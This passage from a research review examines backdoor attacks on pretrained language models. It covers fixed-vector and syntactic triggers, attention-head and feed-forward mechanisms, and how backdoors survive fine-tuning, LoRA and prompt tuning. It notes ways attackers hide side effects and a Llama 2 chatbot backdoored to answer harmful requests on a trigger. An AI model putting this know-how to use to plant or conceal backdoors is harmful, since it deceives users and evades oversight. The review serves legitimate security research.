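| Paraphrases (MRPC) | Accuracy | 81.4 | 31.6 |
| Inference (MNLI) | Accuracy | 83.9 | 33.0 |
| Question answering (SQuAD 2.0) | F1 | 75.0 | 60.9 |
| Named entities | Score | 88.0 | 40.9 |

Question answering suffered least. On clean inputs, most scores fell by less than 1%, but RTE accuracy fell from 65.7% to 60.7%.

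BadPre sets no target label, but on at least some tasks the backdoored model seems to give every triggered input the same label. On the paraphrase task, the F1 score on triggered inputs was exactly 0, so the model never correctly recognised a paraphrase. The simplest explanation is that it labelled every triggered pair "not a paraphrase". An accuracy of about half on two-class sentiment and a third on three-class inference would also fit constant labelling.

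When Chen and colleagues used antonyms instead of random words as the wrong answers, the backdoor had almost no effect after fine-tuning, and the model still classified triggered SST-2 sentences with 92.3% accuracy. They suggest this is because an antonym usually fits the same context as the original word. A model that predicts "bad" where it should predict "good" still has a fairly normal representation of the sentence.

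SynGhost changes both the trigger and the vector. The trigger is a sentence structure, for example one that opens with a subordinate clause, so the attacker paraphrases the text instead of inserting a word. Training determines the vectors by pulling together the output representations of texts with the same structure and pushing apart those with different structures. An earlier attack, *UOR* (2023), had already replaced preset vectors with learned ones, on the grounds that vectors chosen by hand may not suit every pre-trained model.

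Cheng, Du and colleagues tested all four attacks on 17 datasets and counted the datasets where the triggers' average success rate was at least 80%.

| Attack | Trigger | What the trigger produces | Datasets with 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Inserted words | A preset vector | 11 of 17 |
| NeuBA | Inserted symbols | A preset vector | 3 of 17 |
| BadPre | Inserted rare tokens | A representation trained on wrong words | 6 of 17 |
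| SynGhost | Sentence structure | A learned vector | 17 of 17 |

SynGhost has an advantage on long texts because its trigger can occur in every sentence, while the other attacks insert a few tokens. The users in this test trained only the upper part of BERT, which makes it easier for a backdoor to survive. SynGhost lowered clean accuracy more than the other attacks did on many tasks. On SST-2, for instance, the drop was 4.4 points, compared with 1.2 for Shen and colleagues' attack.

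Both attacks also worked with LoRA. Across six datasets, success rates ranged from 95% to 100% for SynGhost and from 77% to 100% for Shen and colleagues' attack.

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) uses a similar fixed-vector backdoor in speech models. The backdoor lowered performance on every downstream task tested, and speech recognition fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

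### What the attacker can't choose

With any of these attacks, the attacker has to test the finished system to learn which label a trigger produces. The label depends on the dataset, the random starting weights of the task layer and how the fine-tuning proceeds, so two companies that download the same pre-trained model may get different labels from the same trigger.

Testing is easy with a public e-mail service because a spammer can send messages to their own account. It is much harder if a company uses the classifier internally and never reveals its decisions. An attacker who only wants the classifier to make errors can skip the test, but some triggered texts will then get their correct label by chance.

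Text generation is a poor fit for this kind of attack. Shen and colleagues tested only classification and named entity recognition, and Cheng, Du and colleagues leave generation to future work. A classifier uses one vector per text, so one constant vector is enough to control it. A generator chooses each new token from the latest vector. If that vector were always the same, the next-token probabilities would be too, and the model would tend to repeat itself rather than write something the attacker wants. A fixed vector is also less necessary for a generator. It helps when the attacker doesn't know what layer will be added for the downstream task, but GPT-2 already contains the layer that turns vectors into words, so the attacker knows it in advance.

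Backdoors in text generators are common in the research literature, but they work differently. Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest in their survey that researchers mostly attacked classifiers at first because a model can easily learn to link a trigger to a label. Attacks on generators became widespread with large language models. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the pre-training text of models that later became agents, and found that their attack succeeded more often in larger models.

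### Side effects on unrelated tasks

A backdoor built for one task can also disturb others. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) put task-specific backdoors into the pre-trained models BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. They then froze the pre-trained weights, trained new layers for unrelated tasks, and compared the labels of clean and triggered texts.

In one test, the backdoor made BERT classify film reviews as negative if they contained the word "Trump". The researchers then used this BERT to sort encyclopedia entries from DBPedia into 14 categories. It labelled 6% of clean entries "animal", but 99.88% of entries in which "Trump" replaced the first word. The backdoor had moved the triggered texts to a region of their own, and the new task layer gave that whole region one label, although the attacker had done nothing to connect the name with animals.

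Sometimes the new label resembles the old one. When the original backdoor made BERT classify news as business, nearly all triggered DBPedia entries were classified as "company", and a backdoor for sports news caused them to be classified as "athlete". But a backdoor for science and technology news produced "animal" again, so similarity of meaning can't explain the effect in general.

The size of the effect varied a lot. Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when clean and triggered texts have the same distribution of labels. With "Trump" as a trigger for positive film reviews, the divergence on DBPedia was 0.96 for BERT but only 0.03 for BART. Two newer models with just over a billion weights also showed side effects. A classifier based on one of them, OPT-1.3B, split clean tweets evenly between two labels but gave 98.8% of triggered tweets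 the same label.

Shen and colleagues' attack aims to affect every downstream task. For a task-specific backdoor, affecting other tasks can make it easier to notice, especially if the trigger is an ordinary word. For example, a user who sorts news with the tampered BERT may notice that articles about Trump are repeatedly classified as sports.

Attackers can reduce this risk by also training the model on other tasks in which triggered texts keep their correct labels, much like the counterexamples in TrojanLM. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues did this with four tasks, BERT's divergence on product descriptions, a task not among the four, fell from 0.96 to 0.001, while the backdoor for film reviews still worked almost 100% of the time.

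## What a trigger does to the attention heads

A backdoor in a BERT model can be in the trigger's embedding, in the layers that process it, or in both. Yang and colleagues created a backdoor by changing only the embedding. Shen and colleagues trained the whole network to produce a fixed vector, so their backdoor could be in either place.

### Swapping the embeddings

To locate the backdoor, Shen and colleagues swapped the embeddings of a backdoored BERT and a clean one to make two hybrid models. They ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through the hybrids and the originals, then compared the output representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones.

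| Hybrid | Text | Similarity to backdoored BERT | Similarity to clean BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean embeddings, backdoored layers | Clean | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Clean embeddings, backdoored layers | Triggered | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored embeddings, clean layers | Clean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Backdoored embeddings, clean layers | Triggered | −0.02 | 0.97 |

This backdoor is in the layers, because the model still produced the attacker's vector with clean embeddings and backdoored layers, but processed triggered text as a clean BERT would when only the embeddings were backdoored.

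The result doesn't apply to every attack. In Yang and colleagues' model, only the trigger's embedding differs from the original, so the same swap would remove the backdoor completely. Embedding surgery followed by RIPPLe changes both the embeddings and the layers. The swap also can't separate the effects of the attention heads from those of the feed-forward networks, because it moves whole layers at once.

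### Two pieces of one trigger

Shen and colleagues inserted the trigger "uw" into "I love the movie", which flipped the label from positive to negative, and combined the attention weights of all the heads in each layer. In the clean BERT, the classification token attends mainly to itself in the first four layers and gives very little weight to the trigger. In the backdoored BERT, the classification token gives a high weight to "u", the first piece of the trigger, from layer 7 to layer 12.

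The backdoor also needs the other piece, "w", even though the classification token attends little to it. Inserting "u" alone never produced the attacker's vector, however many times the researchers repeated it. In the backdoored model, "u" attends to "w" in the first three layers. Apparently the vector for "u" first picks up the information that "w" comes next, and only then does the classification token attend to "u". This helps the attacker, because "u" is also a piece of other words, and a backdoor that responded to it alone could be triggered by accident.

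Shen and colleagues call the token that attracts the attention a star and the tokens that support it planets. To see how planets help, they used the trigger "Don Quixote", which BERT splits into four pieces. In the second-to-last layer, the vectors of these pieces are much more alike in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and closer to the classification token's vector. The researchers believe this resemblance makes the classification token attend to the trigger, but the attention could also cause the resemblance. Attention mixes the contents of the tokens it weighs, so a classification token that has attended to "don" for several layers will come to resemble it.

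They attribute their attack's success mainly to the manipulation of attention scores. The maps fit that view, but each covers only one sentence, and "w" shows that a token can be indispensable even when the classification token barely attends to it.

### Attention focus drifting

To look for the same pattern in many models, Lyu and colleagues trained 900 BERT sentiment classifiers on IMDb reviews, half of them with a backdoor, and another 475 on SST-2, Yelp and Amazon reviews. The triggers were neutral characters, words and short phrases. The researchers planted each backdoor in the pre-trained model and the task layer together and did no clean fine-tuning afterwards, so their results don't cover backdoors that have survived a user's training.

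They say that a head focuses on token $t$ if enough of the $n$ tokens in a text give $t$ their highest weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j \alpha_{ij} = t\right] > \tau$$

The bracket equals 1 for each token $i$ whose largest attention weight goes to $t$, and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ was 0.5 or 0.6 for longer reviews and 0.3 for the short sentences of SST-2. At 0.6, seven out of ten tokens would need to have their largest weight on $t$.

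In attention focus drifting, a head focuses on some token in a clean text but switches to the trigger when it is added. In one example, a head focuses on "brilliant" in a favourable review, but switches to the trigger word "entirely" when that word is added at the start of the sentence.

The researchers sorted the heads by the kind of token they focus on in clean text: a strongly positive or negative word, a separator (here including the classification token, commas and full stops), or any other token. The table gives the percentage of models with at least one drifting head of each kind, first for backdoored models and then for clean ones.

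| Data | Sentiment word | Separator | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 79 / 10 | 86 / 1 | 81 / 18 |
| SST-2 | 74 / 16 | 80 / 1 | 81 / 28 |
| Yelp | 82 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 12 |
| Amazon | 81 / 8 | 89 / 0 | 91 / 28 |

The gap is large everywhere. It looks clearest for separator heads, but Lyu and colleagues counted a separator head only if it showed the pattern in more than 36 sentences, compared with more than 5 for the other kinds. This stricter threshold probably accounts for some of the very low figures for clean models.

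On IMDb, an average of 14 separator heads, 7 heads of the "other" kind and 5 sentiment-word heads drifted. Most were in the last three layers. Fine-tuning, which the researchers used to plant the backdoors, also changes the outputs of these layers the most. The pattern might well differ under layerwise poisoning, which trains the lower layers to respond to the trigger. The share of all heads that drifted is unclear, because the paper gives 8 heads per layer for a version of BERT that normally has 12.

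Two further measurements describe the drifting heads. One is entropy, which for a token's attention weights is

$$-\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

The entropy of a head's attention is zero if one token has all the weight and highest if every token has the same weight. In drifting heads, the average entropy fell on all four datasets when the trigger was present, so their attention narrowed. On IMDb, the drifting separator heads gave the trigger 67% of their attention on average, compared with almost none in clean models.

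The other measurement, attribution, estimates how strongly the prediction depends on each attention weight. The calculation scales a head's weights up from zero to their actual size and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(sA)}{\partial A}\,ds$$

$A$ is the head's table of attention weights, $F$ is the model's output, and $\odot$ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. On IMDb, the average score for attention to the trigger was 0.11 to 0.14 in backdoored models and at most 0.02 in clean ones. Lyu and colleagues conclude that drifting is the most effective way to change a model's output. The measurement can't support that conclusion, because it compares attention weights only with each other, not with the embeddings or feed-forward networks.

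### Counting trigger heads

In a course project titled *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models*, Wang (2024) counted models with a "trigger head", in which most tokens give their highest weight to the trigger and that weight is large. Wang found at least one such head in 90 of 95 backdoored models and in none of 94 clean ones, although the paper gives the share as 93.68%, which corresponds to 89 of 95. The models and test sentences closely resemble those of Lyu and colleagues, so the agreement between the two studies is less independent than it looks.

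Wang also measured how reliably attention moves. Among models with a head that focuses on sentiment words, such a head's attention moved to an inserted neutral word in 51% of clean models and 90% of backdoored ones. In the models where it moved, it did so in 31% of sentences for clean models and 91% for backdoored ones. Occasional movement is therefore normal, but in a backdoored model it happens nearly every time.

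*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation that collects this work, states that trigger tokens "consistently hijack attention". This is a fair description of most of the models, but a fifth of the backdoored SST-2 classifiers had no drifting separator head.

### What attention weights can and can't explain

In 2019 researchers began to argue about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a range of language tasks and found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different attention weights that led to an equivalent prediction, so the original weights can't be the only explanation of that prediction.

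Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answered that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They worked with recurrent networks, an older design. In one test, they froze a set of attention weights and measured how useful the weights were in a diagnostic model. Weights found by the kind of adversarial search that Jain and Wallace had used did poorly, which suggests that the learned weights carry information.

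*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that saliency methods are better than attention for finding the input tokens that matter most, because they are designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expects the debate to continue for some time.

Taking the trigger "cf" out of the review restores the right label, so the trigger clearly matters, but how its effect gets through the network is an open question. Only attention carries information between positions, so in a BERT classifier that uses the classification token, the effect must pass through attention at some point, though the attention weights needn't change for this to happen.

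A trigger with a long enough value vector could dominate a head's output even if the attention map stayed flat, while one with a high attention weight but a negligible value vector would mainly shrink the output. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure the value vectors, so the drifting alone doesn't show which effect the trigger has.

A backdoor may have no trigger word for the heads to attend to. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the length of the input, and an attribution method found no dominant token there, although it easily picked out the trigger word "cf" in an ordinary backdoor.

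To show that attention causes the behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what happens.

### Removing the drifting heads

Lyu and colleagues removed drifting attention heads from their backdoored models. The table shows the resulting gain in accuracy on triggered texts, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | IMDb | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment-word heads | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
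| Separator heads | 22.3 | 15.0 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| Other heads | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| All drifting heads | 30.8 | 23.2 | 32.0 | 21.7 |

The researchers had expected the sentiment-word heads to matter most in a sentiment classifier. They suggest that the separator heads mattered more because there are so many more of them. A head that attends to a separator usually adds almost nothing, so another reason may be that a model can use these heads for a backdoor without much effect on its ordinary behavior.

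Removing all the drifting heads left most of the backdoor in place. The attacks had succeeded 97% to 100% of the time before, so after a gain of 22 to 32 points they still succeeded on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the triggered texts.

Even this gain may overstate the role of attention. Along with the attention weights, Lyu and colleagues blocked the residual connection that carries a token's old vector past the head, so they also removed information that didn't come from attention. They also didn't remove an equal number of random heads for comparison. That matters because, with two labels, a classifier so damaged that it only guesses would get half of the triggered texts right, a gain of nearly 50 points. The experiment makes it likely that the drifting heads contribute to the backdoor, but doesn't show how much.

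### Training heads to attend to the trigger

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) intervened in the opposite direction in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*. They first measured how concentrated the effect was across heads. Averaged over all heads, the trigger received 12.5% of the attention in a backdoored BERT and 4.2% in a clean one. The gap was much larger in the 1% of heads that attended to the trigger most, where the figures were 89% and 21%.

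They then modified ten existing attacks so that the attacker's training also pushed randomly chosen heads to attend to the trigger. The effect was clearest in a difficult setting where only 1% of training examples contained the trigger and all of these kept their correct labels. The table shows attack success rates on SST-2 with BERT.

| Trigger or attack | Ordinary training | With rewarded attention |
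|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 21.8 | 100 |
| Inserted sentence | 57.6 | 100 |
| TrojanLM | 60.6 | 99.6 |
| Fixed vector (Shen and colleagues) | 19.5 | 100 |
| Writing style | 38.4 | 49.1 |
| Sentence structure | 36.1 | 43.9 |

Most of the attacks hardly changed clean accuracy. They succeeded more often when the chosen heads were made to give the trigger a larger share of their attention, and worked well once this share exceeded 60%. The number of heads made little difference.

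This is good evidence that attention to the trigger helps a model learn a backdoor. It doesn't show that a backdoor trained in the ordinary way depends on attention, because a model may use attention when it has been set up to do so and otherwise learn the backdoor another way. The small gains in the last two rows also suggest that attention helps less when the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure, since these have no fixed token and give a head much less to focus on.

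### Similar heads in Llama 2

Jin and colleagues found that triggers of this kind spread attention more widely. Such triggers also weaken repairs that search for drifting heads, so the researchers looked for a sign that doesn't depend on a single word. They planted backdoors in Llama 2, a text generator with 7 billion weights. For each head, they took the attention from the generated tokens back to the prompt, then computed the cosine similarity between pairs of heads.

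In each backdoored model, adding the trigger to the prompt raised the similarity that only the closest 1% of pairs exceed. It rose from 0.91 to 0.99 with a rare-word trigger, from 0.89 to 0.97 with a sentence-structure trigger, and from 0.93 to above 0.99 with a trigger made of several parts. The proposed explanation is that the trigger is such a simple cue that many heads attend to it and ignore the rest of the text.

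The similarity score can't confirm this, because it doesn't depend on which tokens the heads have in common. Large generators often give most of their attention to the first token. Two heads that each give it 95% have a similarity of at least

$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.997$$

whatever they do with the remaining 5%. The heads may therefore be turning to the trigger, or more of them may be falling idle because the model no longer needs the rest of the prompt. The model also writes a different answer when the trigger is present, which changes the tokens whose attention the researchers compare.

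### Flattening one head at a time

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) flattened the attention of single heads in newer generative models, so that a head gave every available token the same weight. The head still passes information on, but it can no longer select which tokens to draw it from.

One model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, opened its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year 2024". Flattening one head in the layer that mattered most reduced the attack's success by 40% to 43%. The reductions ranged from 38% to 60% for two other triggers that the researchers added themselves.

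Oddly, the result for the original trigger hardly depended on which head was flattened. If one head recognised the trigger and the others did unrelated work, flattening most heads should have had little effect. Flattening a head may have disturbed the whole layer. A head that normally attends mostly to the first token and contributes little will, when flattened, add an average of all the tokens to every position, and that disruption could easily make the model leave out the "Aha".

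A second experiment is harder to explain this way. It used a chatbot based on Llama 2 that answered harmful requests when the prompt contained "CalatheaOrnata", a plant name written as one word. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so gibberish would have counted as a success. Flattening a single head in layer 5 or layer 11 cut the success rate by 97% on average, compared with 19% to 28% for layers 4, 6 and 7. The model had gone back to refusing, which suggests that the backdoor depended on attention in those two layers.

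After Lin and colleagues trained two new backdoors into the chatbot, the layers critical to the old trigger changed. The trigger now depended mainly on layers 4, 6 and 7, where flattening a head cut its success by 85% to 96%. For layers 5 and 11, the reduction fell to about 20%. In the Qwen model, the critical layer moved from 18 to 4. Further training can therefore move a backdoor even when its trigger stays the same, so a map of the important heads may soon be out of date.

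### Triggers that reuse the heads for French and German

Activation patching is a more precise intervention, because it copies one activation from one run of a model into another. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used it on Gaperon, a family of generators with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers in the pre-training text, each a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

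The researchers wrote ten fake triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens as the real one. They ran the model on an English text followed by a fake trigger, replaced the output of one head with its average output for the real trigger, and measured the effect on the first word $y$ of the French or German continuation:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, one head replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

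If the replacement raises the word's probability from 1% to 5%, for example, $\Delta$ is $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. Both runs use the same model, so differences between a clean and a poisoned network can't affect the result. To find the heads that normally control the language, the researchers repeated the test without triggers, using outputs from texts written in French or German.

They then compared the ten most important heads from each test. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43. If $m$ heads are shared, the overlap is $m/(20-m)$, so the lists had three to six heads in common. The overlap expected by chance is below 0.01.

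Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through the model's existing language heads rather than through a separate mechanism. The evidence is convincing for how the model produces its output, but part of the overlap comes from the design of the tests. Both measure how much a head raises the probability of the same French or German word, so a head that helps to write French will do well in both, whatever caused the model to switch to French. Recognition of the trigger seems to happen in earlier layers. When they patched whole layers, information about the trigger appeared within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network, whereas the most prominent shared heads for French in the 8-billion-weight model are in layers 27 and 30.

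For German, removing the shared heads made the expected continuation harder to predict than removing the same number of random heads, though the increase in perplexity ranged from 0.2 to 50. For French, removing the shared heads had no significant effect in the two larger models. The researchers suspect that Gaperon's training data contains so much French that the language became a default that depends little on these heads. They leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing heads in the same way.

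### Feed-forward networks

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) found the most important parts of the backdoor outside the attention heads. They studied GPT-2 with 355 million weights and a three-layer toy version. The toy model learned from lists of words in which positive words follow positive ones and negative words follow negative ones. The backdoor made it switch to negative words after one particular positive word.

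After the trigger, the share of negative words among the model's ten likeliest next words was 0.35. Replacing the output of the feed-forward network in any one of the three layers with its average over inputs without the trigger reduced the share to 0. Replacing the attention output in the same way had inconsistent effects. The share rose to 0.44 for layer 2 but fell to 0.08 for layer 3 and to 0 for layer 1, where the replacement also made the model's output incoherent. In a second toy model, which also had neutral words, replacing the attention output in layer 2 or 3 more than doubled the share.

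The toy model could do its task with very little use of attention, because the test inputs were two words long and ended with the trigger, so it could predict the next word from the trigger's own vector. In a BERT classifier, attention has to carry the trigger's effect to the classification token at another position. Lamparth and Reuel may therefore disagree with Lyu and colleagues largely because their tasks differ. In the larger GPT-2, however, the trigger comes some way before the toxic sentence it causes, so attention has to carry information there too. Lamparth and Reuel still consider the early feed-forward networks, together with the embeddings, the most important components in both models.

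Their other tests support a weaker claim, that feed-forward networks seem to be the easiest place for this backdoor but not the only possible one. Patching was inconclusive because inserting activations from ordinary positive words disrupted the model too much. When they froze the feed-forward networks while planting the backdoor, the toy model still learned it, but training took 50% longer and the backdoor's effect was 60% smaller.

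*LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguishes recognising a trigger from controlling the response. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activations down into separate features. Features from attention and feed-forward networks identified prompts containing a language-switching trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, had more effect on the response. Removing some of these suppressed the triggered response, and activating certain others made the model change language without a trigger.

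## How much further training a backdoor survives

Whoever fine-tunes a published model chooses the learning rate, the data and which weights to train, and each choice affects how well a trigger works afterwards. The theory predicts some of these effects, but a few of the measured results are unexpected.

### Learning rate and batch size

Kurita and colleagues tested how well their strongest attack, RIPPLe with embedding surgery, survived changes to the user's settings on SST-2. In this test the attacker had the user's dataset.

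| User's settings | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.00002, batches of 32 | 100% | 92.3% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 65.0% | 90.1% |
| Batches of 8 | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| Plain gradient descent instead of Adam | 100% | 91.4% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 and batches of 8 | 63.1% | 90.7% |

Only the learning rate made much difference. Kurita and colleagues write that smaller batches also weaken the backdoor, but reducing the batch size alone lowered its success rate by only 0.3 points. This is a little surprising, because a user with batches of 8 makes four times as many updates, about 25,000 instead of 6,300. The size of each step seems to matter more than the number of steps. This may be because the effects that the one-step formula ignores grow with the square of the learning rate, so they are about six times as large at the higher rate.

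The attacker can't fix this just by preparing the backdoor at the higher rate too. When Kurita and colleagues tried that, the success rate was 60.2%.

XLNet's backdoor weakened more. With the higher learning rate and smaller batches, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 100% to 40.2%. The success rate of plain poisoning fell to 13.6%, barely above the 12.9% of negative reviews that an untampered XLNet got wrong. But these settings also lowered the untampered model's accuracy from 93.9% to 85.4%.

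On toxicity detection, the strongest attack still succeeded 100% of the time under the same settings when the attacker had the user's dataset, and 82% to 91% of the time with substitute data. The toxicity dataset is smaller than SST-2, so the user's training run has fewer steps, which may partly explain why the backdoor survived.

Kurita and colleagues suggest that users could defend themselves by fine-tuning with a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down, but their results make this defense look unreliable. It would not have stopped the best attack on toxicity detection, and for spam detection any learning rate above 0.00002 made training fail.

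### More data and more passes

Shen and colleagues put nine triggers into one BERT model and fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. As before, they counted how many times they had to insert a trigger to change the label. For most triggers this number stayed about the same on the smaller datasets and began to rise at 128,000 reviews. At that size the model had largely forgotten a few triggers, including the word "serendipity". At 512,000 reviews the attack no longer worked. (Wei and colleagues cite this experiment as showing a sharp drop above 32,000 examples, which is earlier than Shen and colleagues' own description suggests.)

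Shen and colleagues argue that most users will never have this much data, because most classification datasets on Hugging Face contain fewer than 100,000 examples. That is reasonable for a small company, but their main example of a victim is a large e-mail provider building a spam filter, and such a provider could easily have millions of labelled messages. Even the roughly 160,000 Wikipedia comments in the TrojanLM experiments are in the range where these triggers start to weaken.

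Repeating the same data weakens a backdoor much less than adding new data. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 25 epochs, most triggers weakened somewhat in the early epochs and then levelled off. If they used their standard 8,000 reviews, the model processed 200,000 reviews, more than in a single pass over the 128,000-review dataset. They suggest that the model has already converged, so further passes teach it nothing new, while new examples keep changing it. Clean accuracy was above 94% after the first epoch and hardly changed after that.

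Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much newer model, a programming agent with 7 billion weights. Its backdoor still worked 20% of the time after 3,000 clean updates. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered this to 17%, and 800 more lowered it to 16%. When they instead switched to new data at 17%, the success rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

Zhan and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't clean. The branch with new data ran for almost four times as many updates, and its examples were failed attempts at programming tasks, while the original data contained only successful ones. Training an agent on failures may also make it worse at its job. Still, both experiments suggest that a user who wants to weaken a possible backdoor would do better to look for more data before adding epochs.

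### Common words and words that matter to the task

Kurita and colleagues expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word such as "the". Shen and colleagues tested this by using ordinary words as triggers and fine-tuning on 8,000 Amazon reviews. The table gives some of the results from two models.

| Trigger word | Kind of word | Occurrences in the reviews | Insertions needed |
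|---|---|---|---|
| the | Neutral | 40,124 | 1.72 |
| that | Neutral | 8,055 | 4.29 |
| can | Neutral | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| already | Neutral | 256 | 3.16 |
| great | Positive | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| best | Positive | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| bad | Negative | 931 | 14.8 |
| disappointed | Negative | 492 | 2.58 |

The most common word survived best, but the nine words in the first model showed no clear relationship between how often a word occurred and how many insertions it needed. The word "one" was a trigger in both models and needed 4.13 insertions in the first and 4.28 in the second, so the two sets of results are probably comparable.

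The word "the" can be a trigger even though an average review in this dataset already contains it five times. Shen and colleagues found that a few occurrences have no effect and that the model produces the attacker's vector only once their number in a text reaches a certain level. The trigger is therefore an unusually high number of occurrences, which is presumably rare in the user's data, although the word itself is common.

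This changes the rare-word explanation without refuting it. A backdoor can survive if the user's data seldom contain the pattern that activates it, even if the word itself is common in them. The argument that a rare word's embedding hardly changes during fine-tuning can't explain why "the" survives as a trigger, because its embedding is updated in almost every batch. But Shen and colleagues' swapping experiment showed that their backdoor is in the layers, not the embeddings. Rarity should matter more for embedding surgery, and most for Yang and colleagues' attack, which changes only the trigger's embedding.

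Trigger words that matter to the user's task, such as "great" and "bad" in sentiment classification, needed far more insertions than neutral words of similar frequency. Within each group of sentiment words, the more frequent ones were weaker triggers. Shen and colleagues suggest that a sentiment classifier learns mainly from such words, so fine-tuning changes their embeddings, or the attention they receive, more than it does for neutral words.

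The figure for "bad" is hard to interpret, though. Fifteen extra copies of "bad" could well make an untampered classifier label a favourable review negative, so the backdoor may not have caused some of the changed labels. If the trigger instead produces the label "positive", the word's ordinary meaning favours the opposite label, and a high count doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the backdoor.

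### Freezing most of the weights

How well a backdoor survives further training depends most on which weights are trained. Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors with IMDb reviews and then fine-tuned on SST-2, either updating all the weights or using one of several methods that freeze most of them. They used three triggers: the rare word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and a particular sentence structure. The table shows the attack success rates.

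| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 95.9 |
| BERT | Structure | 67.9 | 79.3 | 91.3 | 80.8 |
| RoBERTa | Rare word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 43.8 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa | Structure | 58.5 | 71.1 | 80.6 | 66.4 |
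| LLaMA | Rare word | 33.7 | 100 | 100 | Not tested |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 100 | Not tested |
| LLaMA | Structure | 47.2 | 70.9 | 95.1 | Not tested |

Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoor most in every row. Luong and Chen's results for the rare word also showed LoRA preserving backdoors, but they match these results to the decimal place, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

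The structural trigger lost more than the others under LoRA. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the structure also occurs in the user's clean data, where it has no connection with the attacker's label. This would fit the results for "the" and "bad", which suggest that a trigger survives best when the clean data don't train the model to respond to it differently.

Wei and colleagues tested Shen and colleagues' fixed-vector attack on a RoBERTa model that sorts news articles. The attack's success rate fell steadily as the training set grew under full fine-tuning, but stayed high under prompt tuning. After training on 6,000 examples, triggered texts still produced output vectors close to the attacker's in the prompt-tuned model, whereas in the fully fine-tuned model the vectors had moved far away.

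From this they conclude that prompt tuning is "immune to catastrophic forgetting", which is too strong, because the vectors that the user trains can still change what the frozen weights compute. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, P-tuning v2 more than halved the success of the rare-word trigger in RoBERTa. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the method's larger number of trainable weights, but that can't be the whole explanation, because P-tuning v2 barely weakened the same trigger in BERT.

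Full fine-tuning isn't a dependable remedy either. When the attacker had used SST-2 instead of IMDb, the sentence trigger in LLaMA still worked 99.7% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 14.2% in the table. Zhao and colleagues say that attacks generally last longer when the attacker has the user's data. One exception is the rare-word trigger in BERT, which worked 45.8% of the time with SST-2 and 77.6% with IMDb.

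Freezing the model also helps backdoors survive in text generation. In the TrojanLM experiments, GPT-2's backdoor was 14 to 23 points weaker after full fine-tuning than with the model frozen. Users who choose LoRA lose much of the protection that full fine-tuning accidentally gives.

### Small text generators trained in two rounds

A user may fine-tune a model again for a new task. Cui and colleagues tested repeated fine-tuning on their three small text generators, using a backdoor that made the model refuse to answer. The first round used clean SST-2 data, and the second used mathematics and programming data.

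Not all the plain backdoors that almost disappeared in the first round were strong to begin with. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the plain backdoor's success rate fell to 0%, but it was only 46% before any clean training. The fall from 87% to 4% in the 1-billion-weight LLaMA model is better evidence that clean training can remove a working backdoor.

The backdoor with aligned gradients, which Cui and colleagues built to persist, still had a success rate of 99% to 100% after the second round in all three models. Reversing the order of the two rounds in the Qwen model still left a success rate of 98%. The backdoor also survived fully when the user trained on a version of the film-review task with five sentiment labels instead of two.

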